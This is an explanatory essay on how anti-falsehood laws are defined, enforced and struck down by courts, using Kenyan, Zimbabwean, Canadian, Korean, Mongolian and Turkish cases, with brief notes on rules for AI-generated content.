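# How misinformation laws are used against political dissent, and what this means for rules on AI content

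## What anti-falsehood laws are, and how to tell when one is abused

An anti-falsehood law punishes, corrects or removes statements because they are false or misleading. Governments justify these laws by pointing to fake cures, invented election results and rumours that start riots. Some governments also use them against journalists, opposition politicians and people who joke about the president. Since about 2023 many legislatures have added rules on content made with AI, which raises the question of whether officials can use those rules in the same way.

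A recent prosecution in Kenya had most of the usual features of a case under an anti-falsehood law. On 13 November 2024, someone posted an image on X of a coffin under the Kenyan flag with a military escort, captioned as President William Ruto's body leaving a funeral home. Ruto was alive. Police arrested David Mokaya, a 24-year-old finance student, and prosecutors charged him with false publication under section 22 of the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, according to Citizen Digital's *University student demands Ksh.200M after court acquits him*. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of five million shillings, about US$39,000, according to *Kenya* (2026), a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Prosecutors argued that the image was meant to make people believe the president had died, and a police witness testified that Mokaya had admitted posting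 it, the newspaper Nation (2025) reported.

Fifteen months after the arrest, a Nairobi magistrate acquitted him. The prosecution had failed to link him to the post, and the police had obtained his phone data without a court order. Nation reported that the magistrate also criticized the decision to prosecute and warned that cases touching on the presidency should be handled without political pressure. Two weeks later, Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down section 22. One account, *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026), by the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes the image as AI-generated. If it was, prosecutors were able to bring the case without a rule about AI.

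This prosecution was not clearly an abuse. A fake report of a head of state's death could cause real alarm. As reported, the acquittal was based on the evidence, so the magistrate did not have to decide whether the picture was a hoax, a joke or a comment on the government. Calling the prosecution an abuse therefore requires an argument, and we need to define some terms to make it.

### Falsehoods, and content made by AI

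Researchers usually classify false information by the state of mind of the person spreading it. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a National University of Singapore survey of legislation (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), defines misinformation as false or misleading information shared without malicious intent. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone deliberately creates or spreads to deceive, manipulate or advance an agenda. Someone who forwards a bogus cancer cure believing it works is spreading misinformation, while a seller who knows it is useless is spreading disinformation. The survey's third category, malinformation, is true information used to hurt a person. Legislatures do not always follow the distinction between misinformation and disinformation, and the survey counts 69 instruments that cover people who share false material unintentionally or carelessly.

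Anti-falsehood laws can make publishing false news a crime, let a minister order corrections, or require platforms to remove what an agency has declared untrue. Defamation law also deals with false statements, but its purpose is to protect a particular person's reputation. An anti-falsehood law can easily be written to cover defamation too. Section 23 of Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, for example, covered falsehoods that discredit someone's reputation as well as those that cause panic, and carried up to ten years in prison. CPJ and other groups argued that this brought back criminal defamation, which Kenya's High Court had ruled unconstitutional in 2017.

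An AI content rule is a law or regulation on text, images, audio or video made or altered by AI. It may ban certain material, require platforms to remove it or require a label. Many of these rules concern deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video of real people or events. An AI content rule can apply because of how something was made, regardless of whether it is true. China's 2025 labelling measures cover synthetic text, images, audio and video, accurate or not. South Korea's 2024 amendments on sexually explicit deepfakes punish even possessing or viewing them, even if nobody is deceived.

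### How many there are, and what they allow

Abbas and colleagues collected 409 instruments that governments and other bodies adopted or proposed between 1995 and 2025. The annual number rose from 11 in 2016 to 46 in 2023, 67 in 2024 and 71 in 2025. They found that 282 were in force and 85 were not, and they could not establish the status of the other 42.

These figures count "instruments", a broad term that covers 271 binding laws, 56 items of soft law or policy such as codes and guidelines, 45 bills or drafts, and 32 reports or commentaries. Not every binding law counted is an anti-falsehood law. Of the instruments from 2023 to 2025, half address child safety and only 17 (9%) mention deepfakes or synthetic content. The count also leaves out state and provincial legislation, including the deepfake statutes of individual American states. It includes general laws on defamation, incitement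 or national security only if they contain specific provisions on false or misleading information, although laws without such provisions can be used for the same purpose. In Iran, for instance, the authorities often jail journalists for false information under long-standing defamation laws, as the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) noted in its own study of the field.

CIMA's count is narrower because it relies on keyword searches for phrases such as "fake news" and "false information", and it stops in 2022. It shows a similar rise, with 14 laws from 2011 to 2015 and 91 from 2016 to 2022, including 36 from the first pandemic year. The growth is therefore real, although it would be wrong to call all 409 laws fake-news laws.

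Abbas and colleagues sort these laws into six models, according to what governments do with them. Many instruments combine several models, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Model | What the instrument does | Example | Share of binding instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-policing | Empowers a designated body to decide whether a claim is true or false, usually with powers of correction or removal | Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (2019) | about 25% |
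| Criminal harm prevention | Fines or imprisons people who create or knowingly spread prohibited content | False-information offences in penal codes across Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia | about 45% |
| Platform systems governance | Obliges platforms to assess risks, report on their practices and act on notices | The EU's Digital Services Act | about 35% |
| Victim-centred rights and remedies | Gives identifiable people a criminal or civil remedy for intimate-image abuse, impersonation or harmful deepfakes | South Korea's 2024 deepfake amendments | about 6% |
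| Provenance regulation | Requires labels, watermarks or disclosure for AI-made content, or verification of a user's identity | China's deep synthesis provisions (2023) | 4% |
| Resilience-based approaches | Promotes media literacy and coordination without binding duties | National media-literacy plans | none (soft law only) |

Anti-falsehood laws fall mostly under truth-policing and criminal harm prevention. AI content rules fall mostly under victims' remedies and provenance, though the South Korean amendments also carry criminal penalties. Most new rules since 2023 concern platform duties, victims' remedies and provenance, and governments have generally added them without repealing the older offences.

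The powers in these instruments are a better guide than the models to what an official can do to a speaker. Of the 409 instruments, 287 (70%) provide for fines and 242 (59%) for imprisonment. A power to require removal appears in 169 (41%), and a power to require correction, the mildest of these tools, in 107 (26%). In 104 (25%), some body has the power to rule on truth or falsity.

Three terms for these powers recur in the debate. An executive determination is a binding finding by a minister, police force or government agency that a statement is false or unlawful. A correction direction, the usual remedy in Singapore, is an order to attach an official correction to a statement that stays online. A takedown order requires a platform to remove or block content.

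The percentages are based on all 409 entries, including bills that never passed and reports that give no one any power, so they do not show the share of laws in force. They also describe what the texts say, not how they are enforced, and a law may carry a prison term for years without a single prosecution.

### The three-part test and the chilling effect

The usual standard for judging limits on speech is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information and ideas, and allows states to restrict it only if they meet what lawyers call the three-part test. First, a clear law must set out the restriction, so that people can know beforehand what they may not say. Second, the restriction must serve one of the legitimate aims listed in the article: protecting the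 rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that a milder measure would not work and the penalty fits the harm.

Because accuracy is not on the list of aims, a government cannot justify a punishment just by showing that a statement was false. It has to connect the falsehood to one of the listed harms. International special rapporteurs on freedom of expression have concluded, in declarations that CIMA quotes, that general bans on "false news" or other equally vague categories are incompatible with international standards and that states should abolish them.

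A law's protected interest is what it is said to guard, such as public health or an election, and naming one is easy. In the Singapore dataset, 167 instruments address national security or terrorism and 91 use terms such as "public order" or "disturbance", and a determined prosecutor can fit a great deal of speech under either. Telling whether a law is abused therefore depends mostly on its clarity and proportionality.

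In March 2026, Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down sections 22 and 23 of the Cybercrimes Act as too unclear under the country's constitution. The judges called them "akin to unguided missiles", according to CPJ's *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026). As ICJ Kenya's *Court of Appeal declares sections of Cybercrimes Act unconstitutional* (2026) summarises it, the provisions were so wide that they could catch people who forward a message without knowing it is false. The same judges upheld section 27, on cyber harassment, because they found its wording clear. That section carries up to ten years for a communication that "detrimentally affects" the recipient, and police have used it several times to arrest journalists. Reasonable courts can evidently disagree about what counts as clear. In the Supreme Court of Kenya's *The Speaker National Assembly v The Bloggers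 Association of Kenya* (2026), the Speaker asked for more time to appeal, so the ruling on sections 22 and 23 may not be final.

Vague wording and heavy penalties can have a chilling effect even when nobody is convicted, because people hold back lawful speech for fear of punishment or legal costs. Peter Maseke Mwita, a crime and court reporter in Mombasa, spent seven days in police custody over a WhatsApp message alleging links between a local politician and a gang. He says he meant to send it to a police officer he had asked for comment, but sent it to a news group by mistake. He told CPJ that he has avoided crime stories since his release. A lawyer who defends people charged under the act also told CPJ that outspoken clients "go silent" online after an arrest. CIMA argues that such laws affect a whole society in this way, because a government cannot arrest everyone who posts something it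 dislikes but can deter others with a few public cases.

People are more confident that these arrests deter others from speaking than the evidence warrants. Mwita and the lawyer's clients had already been arrested, but it is much harder to establish how many bystanders read about them and deleted a draft.

### Five facts about a case

The three-part test works best for judging the wording of a law and the size of a penalty. It helps less when officials enforce a clear and modest law only against people who annoy them, and a law that fails the test badly may go unused. Officials abuse a law when they apply it to criticism, reporting or satire that its stated purpose does not cover, or when they apply it selectively to the government's critics.

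Five facts about a case help show whether an anti-falsehood law has been abused: who the target was, who complained, what the speech was about, how the case ended, and how the process itself burdened the accused. This list draws heavily on *Repression by Legal Means* (2024), a German Institute for Global and Area Studies publication that uses more than 200 cases from Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand between 2018 and mid-2023.

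The targets in that study were mainly journalists, academics and activists. This alone proves little about whether enforcement was selective, because journalists publish for a living and would often be among the targets even if enforcement were fair. A comparison with government supporters who spread similar falsehoods and whom the police never contacted would show selectivity, but that comparison is usually missing.

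Who filed the complaint can be more revealing. Albert Ojwang, a Kenyan blogger, was accused of publishing false information after posts about police corruption. KBC's *IG Kanja details events leading to death of Albert Ojwang* reports that his arrest followed a formal complaint from Eliud Lagat, the deputy inspector general whom the posts were said to accuse. An investigation cannot be assumed to be neutral when the person criticized is also a police commander. Ojwang died in custody in June 2025, and CPJ writes that a post-mortem found he had probably been beaten to death.

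One sign of abuse is a weak connection between the subject of the speech and the interest the law protects. A public-health law clearly applies to someone selling a fake vaccine, but much less clearly to a reporter who writes about how the ministry bought the real one. In the six Asian countries, according to *Repression by Legal Means*, the definition of "fake news" widened during the pandemic to include criticism and exposés of the government. Political subject matter alone doesn't prove abuse, because a false polling date is political speech and can still cause people to miss their chance to vote.

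Case outcomes are ambiguous evidence of abuse. Frequent acquittals and abandoned charges suggest that officials bring cases they cannot win, perhaps because they have some aim other than a conviction. They also suggest that the courts are doing their job. According to the Asian study, most of its cases against journalists and activists would not hold up in court, but this is an assessment of the charges, not a count of verdicts. Convictions are informative only to the extent that the court is independent.

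A prosecution also burdens the accused regardless of the verdict. One Thai environmental activist had to attend court once a month for five years. Thai activists with free legal help still spent between US$10,000 and US$15,000 over four or five years. Walden Bello, a Philippine academic facing two counts of cyber libel, put the cost of going all the way to the Supreme Court at about US$40,000. Detention, bail and the loss of a phone or laptop add to the burden.

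We can try this on an invented case. A country makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to publish false information that endangers public health. A provincial reporter writes that the district hospital ran out of oxygen one night and six patients died. In fact four died. The health minister's office complains the next morning. Police hold the reporter for nine days and keep her phone and laptop. Fourteen months later, the prosecutor drops the charge without giving a reason. The month she was arrested, a radio host close to the governing party told his listeners that the cholera vaccine causes infertility, and nobody investigated him.

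This was abuse even though the reporter did publish a falsehood. Writing six instead of four endangered nobody's health, and her story was really about the performance of the ministry whose head complained. She was held for nine days and lost her work equipment, though no court ever looked at the charge. The radio host's case offers a comparison that real cases tend to lack, because his false claim fell squarely within the purpose of the law and the authorities did not respond to it.

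In a different version of the case, the reporter writes that drinking diluted bleach cures cholera. A doctor complains after treating three readers for poisoning, police summon the reporter without arresting her, and a court fines her within two months. This is the use the law was made for, although the target is still a journalist and a three-year maximum sentence may still be disproportionate under the three-part test.

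Mokaya's case falls somewhere between these two. Within two days of a complaint about a post said to target the head of state, superiors had sent an officer from the Serious Crimes Unit at headquarters to Eldoret, where Mokaya was, according to Citizen Digital's *Chief Inspector testifies in case against student accused of publishing post*. The evidence was poor, part of it was unlawfully obtained, and the student lived with the charge for over a year. All of that points towards abuse, but the caption did state something false and alarming as fact. It would help to know how the same unit handles fake death notices for opposition leaders.

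### What enforcement records leave out

Applying these questions to a whole law requires a record of the known orders, arrests, charges, dismissals and convictions under it, including who was targeted and for what. Such records are uneven, and their errors do not all bias the results in the same direction.

Enforcement records are most complete where the state publishes them. Abbas and colleagues drew their most detailed case studies from places with extensive public reporting, especially Singapore and the European Commission, and they warn that visible enforcement may reflect good record-keeping more than frequent use of the laws. A government that publishes nothing can look milder than Singapore while jailing far more people. Published totals may also be too broad to use. Chinese prosecutors reported charging 323,000 people in 2023 with crimes committed over the internet, but that figure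 combines online rumours with telecommunications fraud and gambling, so it doesn't show how many people were charged for a falsehood.

Arrests are undercounted almost everywhere, since someone the police hold overnight and release may leave no court file. Collins Kweyu, a Kenyan photojournalist, spent a night in detention after he asked a judge to comment on corruption allegations, and the investigation against him was then dropped. CPJ could describe the episode because he talked to them. Global counts miss most such people. For 2022, CPJ counted 39 journalists in prison on false-information charges, out of almost 400 in prison for any reason, according to CIMA. A count of imprisoned journalists would not include a student on bail, like Mokaya.

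The organisations that fill the gaps add their own bias because they look for bad cases. *Repression by Legal Means* covers only civic actors, so it can show how officials treat critics but not what share of all false-information cases involve critics. Lists compiled by press-freedom groups have the same limitation. To support a claim that a law is used "mostly" against dissent, researchers also need a count of ordinary cases, such as those against fraudsters and pranksters, and few countries have one.

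Speech that a law deters leaves no record. If prosecutions under the law fall from fifty a year to five, officials may have become more restrained, or people may have stopped posting the things that used to get them arrested, and you can't tell which from the five remaining cases.

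## How the law defines a falsehood

People sometimes hold back lawful speech because the law doesn't make clear what it bans. At other times, the law is clear but bans too much. Critics often call both faults vagueness, but they need different fixes. Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko (2026) distinguish them in *Chilling Effect and Fake News Laws*. A ban on all lies is clear but extremely broad, since it would cover a man who falsely tells his aunt that he likes her cooking. A ban on falsehoods that endanger social stability covers less speech as written, but nobody can know in advance which falsehoods a prosecutor will think are dangerous in that way.

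A clear but broad law suppresses speech mostly through enforcement, while a vague law also leads people to censor themselves and lets officials decide afterwards what it covered. Under the three-part test, a vague law fails the requirement of clarity, and a broad one is more likely to fail on necessity and proportionality.

Legislators can fix vagueness by adding definitions, but this doesn't help much if the definitions are very broad. APDIGH's *Vague "Public Harm" Definitions Criminalize Protest*, an advocacy group's critique of a draft misinformation bill, quotes a definition of "unrest" that includes "widescale protests" and a definition of "fear" that includes anxiety about how a public institution is run. APDIGH calls these definitions vague, but their breadth seems the bigger problem, because they plainly cover a mistaken claim that leads people to protest.

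### The Chilling Effect Ranking

Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko devised the Chilling Effect Ranking to compare anti-falsehood laws in seven Asian jurisdictions. They rate each jurisdiction on eight parameters, and a high rating means they expect a strong chilling effect.

Clarity is how precisely the law sets out what it bans, and breadth is how much speech the ban covers. The authors give clarity the most weight because they think unclear wording creates self-censorship, while other faults mostly make it worse. They then ask whether the speaker must have known the statement was false, whether the speaker must have intended harm, and whether anyone has to assess the harm it actually did. Judicial oversight is how far independent courts can narrow the law and check officials. Severity of penalties covers corrections and removals as well as fines and prison. Broader implications include damage to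 other rights, such as the right to health when a pandemic law keeps medical information from the public, and the risk that other governments will copy the law without its safeguards. The authors also discuss who has to prove truth or falsity, but do not score it.

| Parameter | Singapore | China | Malaysia | Taiwan | Hong Kong | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High | High | High | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |
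| Breadth | High | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Knowledge of falsity | Low | Moderate | High | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Intent to harm | Low | Moderate | Low | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Assessment of actual harm | High | Moderate | High | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Judicial oversight | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
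| Severity of penalties | High | High | High | High | Moderate | High | High |
| Broader implications | High | High | Not rated | High | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Overall | High | High | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

None of the seven gets a low rating overall. The clarity scores are poor partly because China, Malaysia and Taiwan all use the word "rumours" without defining it. A rumour can be true, since the word may only mean that nobody knows the source.

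The ranking is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko describe Taiwan's chilling effect as moderate in their introduction and high in their results, and they give no rule for combining the ratings. Japan is rated worse than Singapore on both knowledge and intent but better overall, presumably because of its clearer wording and its courts. More importantly, the ratings are based on statutes, court rulings and published accounts of enforcement, not on how much speech people withheld. Their view that unclear wording is the main cause of self-censorship is plausible, but the scores depend on that assumption, so they can't confirm it.

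### Facts, opinions, predictions and jokes

Even the word "false" is less clear than it looks. Imagine some posts about a flood in which 14 people drowned:

- "Forty people drowned" is a false statement of fact.
- A post that lists the three villages where relief came late, and leaves out the nine where it came on time, misleads by selection, although every word of it is true.
- "The relief effort was a disgrace" is an opinion.
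- "The dam will burst in the next storm" is a prediction. Nobody can check it yet, though it may imply that the speaker knows something about the dam.
- "Minister declares floodwater dry" is satire. It is literally false, and its author doesn't expect anyone to believe it.

A law limited to false statements of fact should cover only the claim about forty deaths. Several laws go further. China bans "distorting facts", and Japan's Broadcasting Act has a similar rule. Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko warn that officials could use such wording against a journalist's interpretation of accurate figures. Malaysia's communications law covers false comments, requests and suggestions, although it is hard to see how a request could be false. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says that penalties should not apply to expression that cannot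 be verified. Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko take this to protect opinion, satire and art.

Courts still have to decide which statements are fact and which are opinion. In the Supreme Court of Zimbabwe's *Chavunduka and others v Minister of Home Affairs and another* (2000), Chief Justice Gubbay wrote that people can't divide statements neatly into the two. Metaphor, sarcasm and comedy are often literally false but substantially correct, or they express an opinion. For example, a striker who calls her manager a fascist is usually giving her opinion of him, not claiming that he belongs to a fascist party.

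### One sentence under three laws

Many laws leave it to whoever enforces them to decide what counts as false. *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (2024), by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a policy research centre, reviewed 32 "fake news" policies that 31 countries proposed or enacted between 2020 and 2023. Only seven explicitly define fake or false news, and four of those try to separate accidental from intentional falsehoods. Fourteen clearly give the government, or a body within it, the authority to decide what is false. The other 18 are vague or silent on who decides, which CNTI thinks leaves the decision to the government by default. The count of seven may be slightly low, because the coders excluded definitions that a law only implied. Of the 18 policies with no clear decision-maker, 11 were parts of wider COVID-19 rules, whose drafters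 may have given little thought to the question.

Three of the texts that CNTI quotes show how much the wording can matter. Someone who says "the government is hiding the true number of deaths" is claiming both that the real number differs from the published one and that officials know this and are hiding it.

The Greek law covers false news that could cause "concern or fear among citizens" or weaken people's trust in the economy, national defence or public health. The Hungarian law covers an untrue fact or a "misrepresented true fact" about a public danger if it could cause unrest in a larger group of people at the site of the danger. The pandemic rules in Botswana and South Africa used identical wording to cover statements made "with the intention to deceive any other person" about COVID-19, someone's infection or the government's measures.

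The table is based on the literal wording of these texts, which date from the pandemic years. It does not account for general rules of criminal law, which might add a requirement of intent.

| Who says it | Greece | Hungary | Botswana and South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse during the COVID-19 epidemic, who believes it but is wrong | Offence | Offence, if it could cause unrest at the site | No offence, as she did not mean to deceive |
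| A blogger during the same epidemic, who made it up | Offence | Offence, on the same condition | Offence |
| A statistician who notices that the ministry's published method leaves out COVID-19 deaths at home | Unclear: the gap is real, but "hiding" may be false | More likely an offence, as a "misrepresented true fact" | No offence, unless he meant to deceive |
| A soldier's mother after an army training accident, who believes it but is wrong | Offence | Probably no offence, unless the accident counts as a public danger | No offence, as it is not about COVID-19 |

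The Greek wording is the broadest, because almost any news about deaths can cause concern. Hungary limits the offence to the site of the danger, but in a national epidemic a prosecutor could argue that the site is the whole country. The Hungarian text is also the riskiest for the statistician, whose figures are correct.

Of the three wordings, Botswana and South Africa's best protects people who make honest mistakes. But limiting a law to a narrow subject doesn't prevent abuse. CNTI reports that Zimbabwe used bans on false health information to persecute journalists who questioned COVID-19 policy or exposed corruption in buying medical supplies.

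All of this assumes that the police start from the text of the law. In the six Asian countries covered by *Repression by Legal Means*, law-enforcement agencies stretched "fake news" to include criticism, mostly without a dedicated fake-news law. Malaysia passed one in 2018 and repealed it in 2019, but elsewhere government agencies based the accusation on existing provisions on rumours, hoaxes or inciting content, such as two articles of a 1946 Indonesian law. In Indonesia, two human rights activists, Haris Azhar and Fatia Maulidiyanti, faced charges over a YouTube video about the business interests of a minister and others in gold mining in Papua, but were eventually acquitted. The study doesn't compare countries with vague laws to countries with precise ones, so we can't infer from it that better definitions would have restrained the police.

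### When only the government has the evidence

A claim about hidden deaths is also hard to test, because the ministry holds the death records. If the claim is true, the officials who could confirm it have a reason not to.

A South Korean case had the same difficulty. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Criminal Penalty on False Communication* (2017), prosecutors charged someone who had posted that the country's foreign reserves had run out and that the government had ordered seven major banks and large exporters to stop buying dollars. An outsider could check the claim about reserves against official figures. But if the government had quietly given such an order, only officials and the companies that received it would have known.

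Officials can also call a statement false because of a wrong detail when its main point is right. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for making false comments after he warned fellow doctors about cases of SARS. The patients had COVID-19, a new disease caused by a closely related virus, so Li had the name wrong, but his colleagues would have been safer if they had acted on his warning. The police withdrew the reprimand that March.

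### Why courts have struck these offences down

The Zimbabwean case also began with a claim that outsiders could not check. In January 1999 the Standard, a weekly newspaper in Harare, reported that the army had arrested 23 of its members over an attempted coup. Military police arrested the editor, Mark Chavunduka, and the reporter, Ray Choto, gave himself up. The authorities held both men at a secret location, according to CPJ's *Supreme Court Dismisses Charges Against Two Tortured Journalists*. Prosecutors charged them with publishing a false statement likely to cause "fear, alarm or despondency". The charge carried up to seven years in prison unless the accused could show they had taken reasonable steps to check the statement.

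The Supreme Court of Zimbabwe struck the offence down as both vague and too broad, without deciding whether the story was true. The offence was vague because it depended on a statement's likely effect, even if that effect never occurred, so people could not know what was prohibited. It was too broad because almost anything newsworthy will frighten or depress somebody, and because "false" covered honest errors as well as lies. Gubbay gave the example of a report that mistakenly puts the number of dead in a bus accident at fifty instead of forty-nine.

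The judges treated vagueness as enough to decide the case, because a restriction that people cannot understand does not count as authorised by law. They also held that the offence was not justifiable in a democratic society. The state had not prosecuted anyone under it since independence in 1980, which made it hard to argue that the country needed it.

Gubbay relied heavily on the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Zundel* (1992). Ernst Zundel had published a pamphlet that called the Holocaust a myth. The Canadian offence was much narrower than the Zimbabwean one in the state of mind it required, because it applied only to someone who wilfully published a statement "that he knows is false". The statement also had to cause, or be likely to cause, "injury or mischief to a public interest".

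Four of the seven judges still found it unconstitutional. They held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is deliberately false, since false statements can sometimes have value and it is hard to establish that a statement is entirely false. They also found that Parliament had never identified a pressing problem for the offence to solve. The offence descended from a medieval rule against slandering nobles, and the majority refused to give it a modern purpose, such as fighting racism, that its history did not support.

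They objected to the wording mainly because "injury or mischief to a public interest" could cover almost any controversial claim. Justice McLachlin's examples, which Gubbay quoted at length, included an activist who says that British Columbia's rainforest is being destroyed and a doctor who calls an outbreak of meningitis an epidemic. A jury might later decide that either statement was false and harmful.

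South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in 2010, in the case about the dollar order. The law punished false communication made with intent to harm the "public interest". According to CYRILLA's *Criminal Penalty on False Communication*, the court found the law unclear because it did not define that harm. Requiring intent does little to protect speakers if nobody knows what counts as harming the public interest.

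In Mongolia, Article 13.14 of the Criminal Code made it a crime to spread false information. Police had received 697 complaints under it by 25 December 2024, 16 of them related to journalists, according to CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms. In July 2024, a court sentenced the journalist Naran Unurtsetseg to four years and nine months on five charges, including this one.

Mongolia's Constitutional Court ruled the article unconstitutional on 25 November 2025. The challenge concerned restrictions based on vague terms such as "false" and "misleading", according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Mongolia 2025*. The ruling suspended the article at once, but parliament must accept it before the repeal is complete (International IDEA, *Mongolia*, 2025).

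Governments often try again after a court strikes down a law. Zimbabwe's next law made "publishing a falsehood" punishable by up to two years in jail, and the authorities charged 16 journalists under the act in a year. The court struck down that clause too, and government lawyers did not try to defend it. By then, the Mail & Guardian reported, the government had sent parliament an amended version that required proof of intent. CNTI's review, two decades after *Chavunduka*, found that Zimbabwe had a penalty of up to 20 years.

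In December 2025, South Korea's National Assembly voted 170 to 3 for heavy punitive damages against media that publish "false or fabricated information" (Kim, 2025, *South Korea OKs bill targeting false information*). According to the entertainment site allkpop, the definition covers information that is false or fabricated, infringes personal rights or the public interest, and is published to cause harm or gain a benefit (*South Korea's National Assembly passes anti-false information bill led by Democratic Party*, 2025). The Constitutional Court had earlier found the term "public interest" too unclear for a criminal offence.

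### Whether courts can narrow the wording instead

The three dissenting judges in *Zundel* thought the majority was asking too much of the legislature, since laws are full of open terms that judges routinely interpret. They would have confined "public interest" to the rights that Canada's constitution treats as fundamental, so that only a deliberate lie likely to seriously harm those rights would be a crime. They also pointed out that courts decide every day whether statements are true. In their view, Zundel had fabricated basic facts and misrepresented his sources, which went beyond offering an unpopular reading of history.

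Italy is good evidence for their side. Its criminal code prohibits false news that disturbs public order, and the Constitutional Court has upheld the article three times. Gubbay recounted that Italian judges had also greatly narrowed it, ruling in 1955 that it did not apply to mistakes and in 1974 that a threat to public order had to meet a high threshold. The last successful prosecution that Gubbay knew of was in 1968.

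I think the dissenters are right that an open term alone is not a fatal flaw. But a court can only narrow an offence after someone has been charged, and the first people charged suffer in the meantime. Chavunduka and Choto had already been secretly detained when their judges considered the wording. Narrowing an offence also requires judges willing to rule against the government.

Narrow interpretation by courts also works better for vague laws than for broad ones. A court can settle what "public order" means, but if a statute expressly punishes falsehoods that cause "concern", a judge who wants to protect ordinary news has to rewrite it. The *Zundel* majority similarly objected that the dissenters' approach read into the offence content that Parliament had not put there. A legislature that wants the Italian result can write the limits into the law by excluding mistakes and requiring a serious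 threat to public order.

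## Harm, intent and the burden of proof

Several legislatures require prosecutors to show that a falsehood did or could have done harm, that the speaker knew it was false, or that the speaker wanted to hurt someone. Turkey put strict-sounding conditions like these into a law in 2022, as the United States had done in a similar way in 1798. Both governments then used their laws against the press.

### Actual, likely and presumed harm

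Suppose someone falsely posts that a dam has burst. If the law requires actual harm, prosecutors must show that the post caused damage, such as injuries in the rush to leave town. If it requires likely harm, they only need to convince a judge that the post could have caused a panic, even if it didn't. Other laws presume that publishing a falsehood is harmful, so prosecutors don't have to prove actual or likely harm.

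Governments have a reasonable argument against requiring actual harm. If police can act only after a rumour has led to a lynching, the law can't protect the victim. But likely harm is a prediction, which Zimbabwe's Supreme Court objected to, and a defendant will struggle to disprove it.

The Asian laws that Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko examined give judges little help in assessing harm. Malaysia's Penal Code covers statements likely to cause public fear or alarm that may lead someone to commit an offence against the state or public tranquillity. Taiwan punishes rumours spread in a way "sufficient to undermine public order and peace", but doesn't define "sufficient". In China, fabricated information must seriously disturb public order, which seems to require actual harm, but the criminal code sets no threshold for a serious disturbance.

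### Interests held by people and by the state

Who suffers the harm also matters. A false polling date hurts the voters who miss the election, and a fake cure hurts the patients who take it. These people are worse off because the statement was false, whereas the correct date would have hurt nobody.

Some laws protect the state's own interests, such as the army's reputation. Singapore's anti-falsehood law covers false statements that may "diminish public confidence" in how the government does its job, or harm "friendly relations" with other countries. True statements can damage these interests too. An accurate report that soldiers shot civilians hurts the army's reputation at least as much as an invented one. Requiring harm therefore doesn't separate lies from accurate reporting, and the case depends on whether the statement was false and who has to prove it.

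States do have interests worth protecting. A fake announcement that the army has surrendered could get soldiers killed, and a false rumour about a country's reserves could cost people their savings. In both cases, a prosecutor can say who would get hurt. Confidence in the government is different because critics usually mean to reduce it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also doesn't list it as a legitimate aim for restricting expression, although a government can often describe the same criticism as a threat to national security or public order.

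### What the speaker knew and wanted, and who must prove it

A person can know that a statement is false without intending harm, or intend harm while believing the statement is true. A man who posts a fake photo of a shark in a flooded street knows that it is fake, but he only wants to amuse people. A nurse who accuses her hospital's director of stealing medicine may want him sacked and may be mistaken, but she believes what she says. Most political critics are in her position. A law that applies only when speakers know their statements are false protects them, but one that requires only an intent to harm may not.

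The harm a speaker must intend can also be trivial. Malaysia's communications law covers false content intended to "annoy", according to Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko, and a Hong Kong ordinance covers knowingly false messages sent to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety". A journalist who exposes a minister's expenses probably knows that the report will annoy the minister.

The burden of proof determines the outcome when nobody can establish the truth. Suppose a reporter writes that a minister took a bribe, but her two sources are afraid to testify and the minister denies it. The court should acquit her if the prosecution must prove the story false, but will convict her if she must prove it true, even though the minister may well have taken the money. Laws that offer truth as a defence can shift the burden to the speaker in this way. On Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko's reading, Singapore's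 Court of Appeal has also placed the burden on speakers. The UN Human Rights Committee is more protective of false statements about public figures, and opposes penalties when people publish them in error and without malice.

### Turkey's Article 217/A

Article 217/A of the Turkish Penal Code came into force on 18 October 2022. Söylemez, in *Disinformation law*, quotes the text, under which a conviction requires all of the following:

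- The information was false.
- It concerned the country's internal and external security, public order or general health.
- The accused spread it publicly.
- The way they spread it was likely to disturb public peace.
- They acted purely to create anxiety, fear or panic among the public.

The penalty is one to three years in prison. The article requires only that harm be likely, so a person can be convicted even if nobody panicked. However, the word "purely" makes the condition on intent look strict, and it should protect a reporter who wants to inform readers, even if the news frightens them. Feti Yıldız, a senior politician in a party allied with the government, repeatedly assured parliament that the authorities would not use the article against journalists.

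The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had urged Turkey not to enact the article. *Censorship Law Cases* (2026), a report by the Media and Law Studies Association (MLSA), a Turkish group that monitors trials, describes the Constitutional Court's ruling in November 2023. A majority upheld the article, reasoning that there is no offence unless all its conditions are met. The dissenting judges, including the court's president, Zühtü Arslan, objected that this left people relying on officials to interpret the law in good faith.

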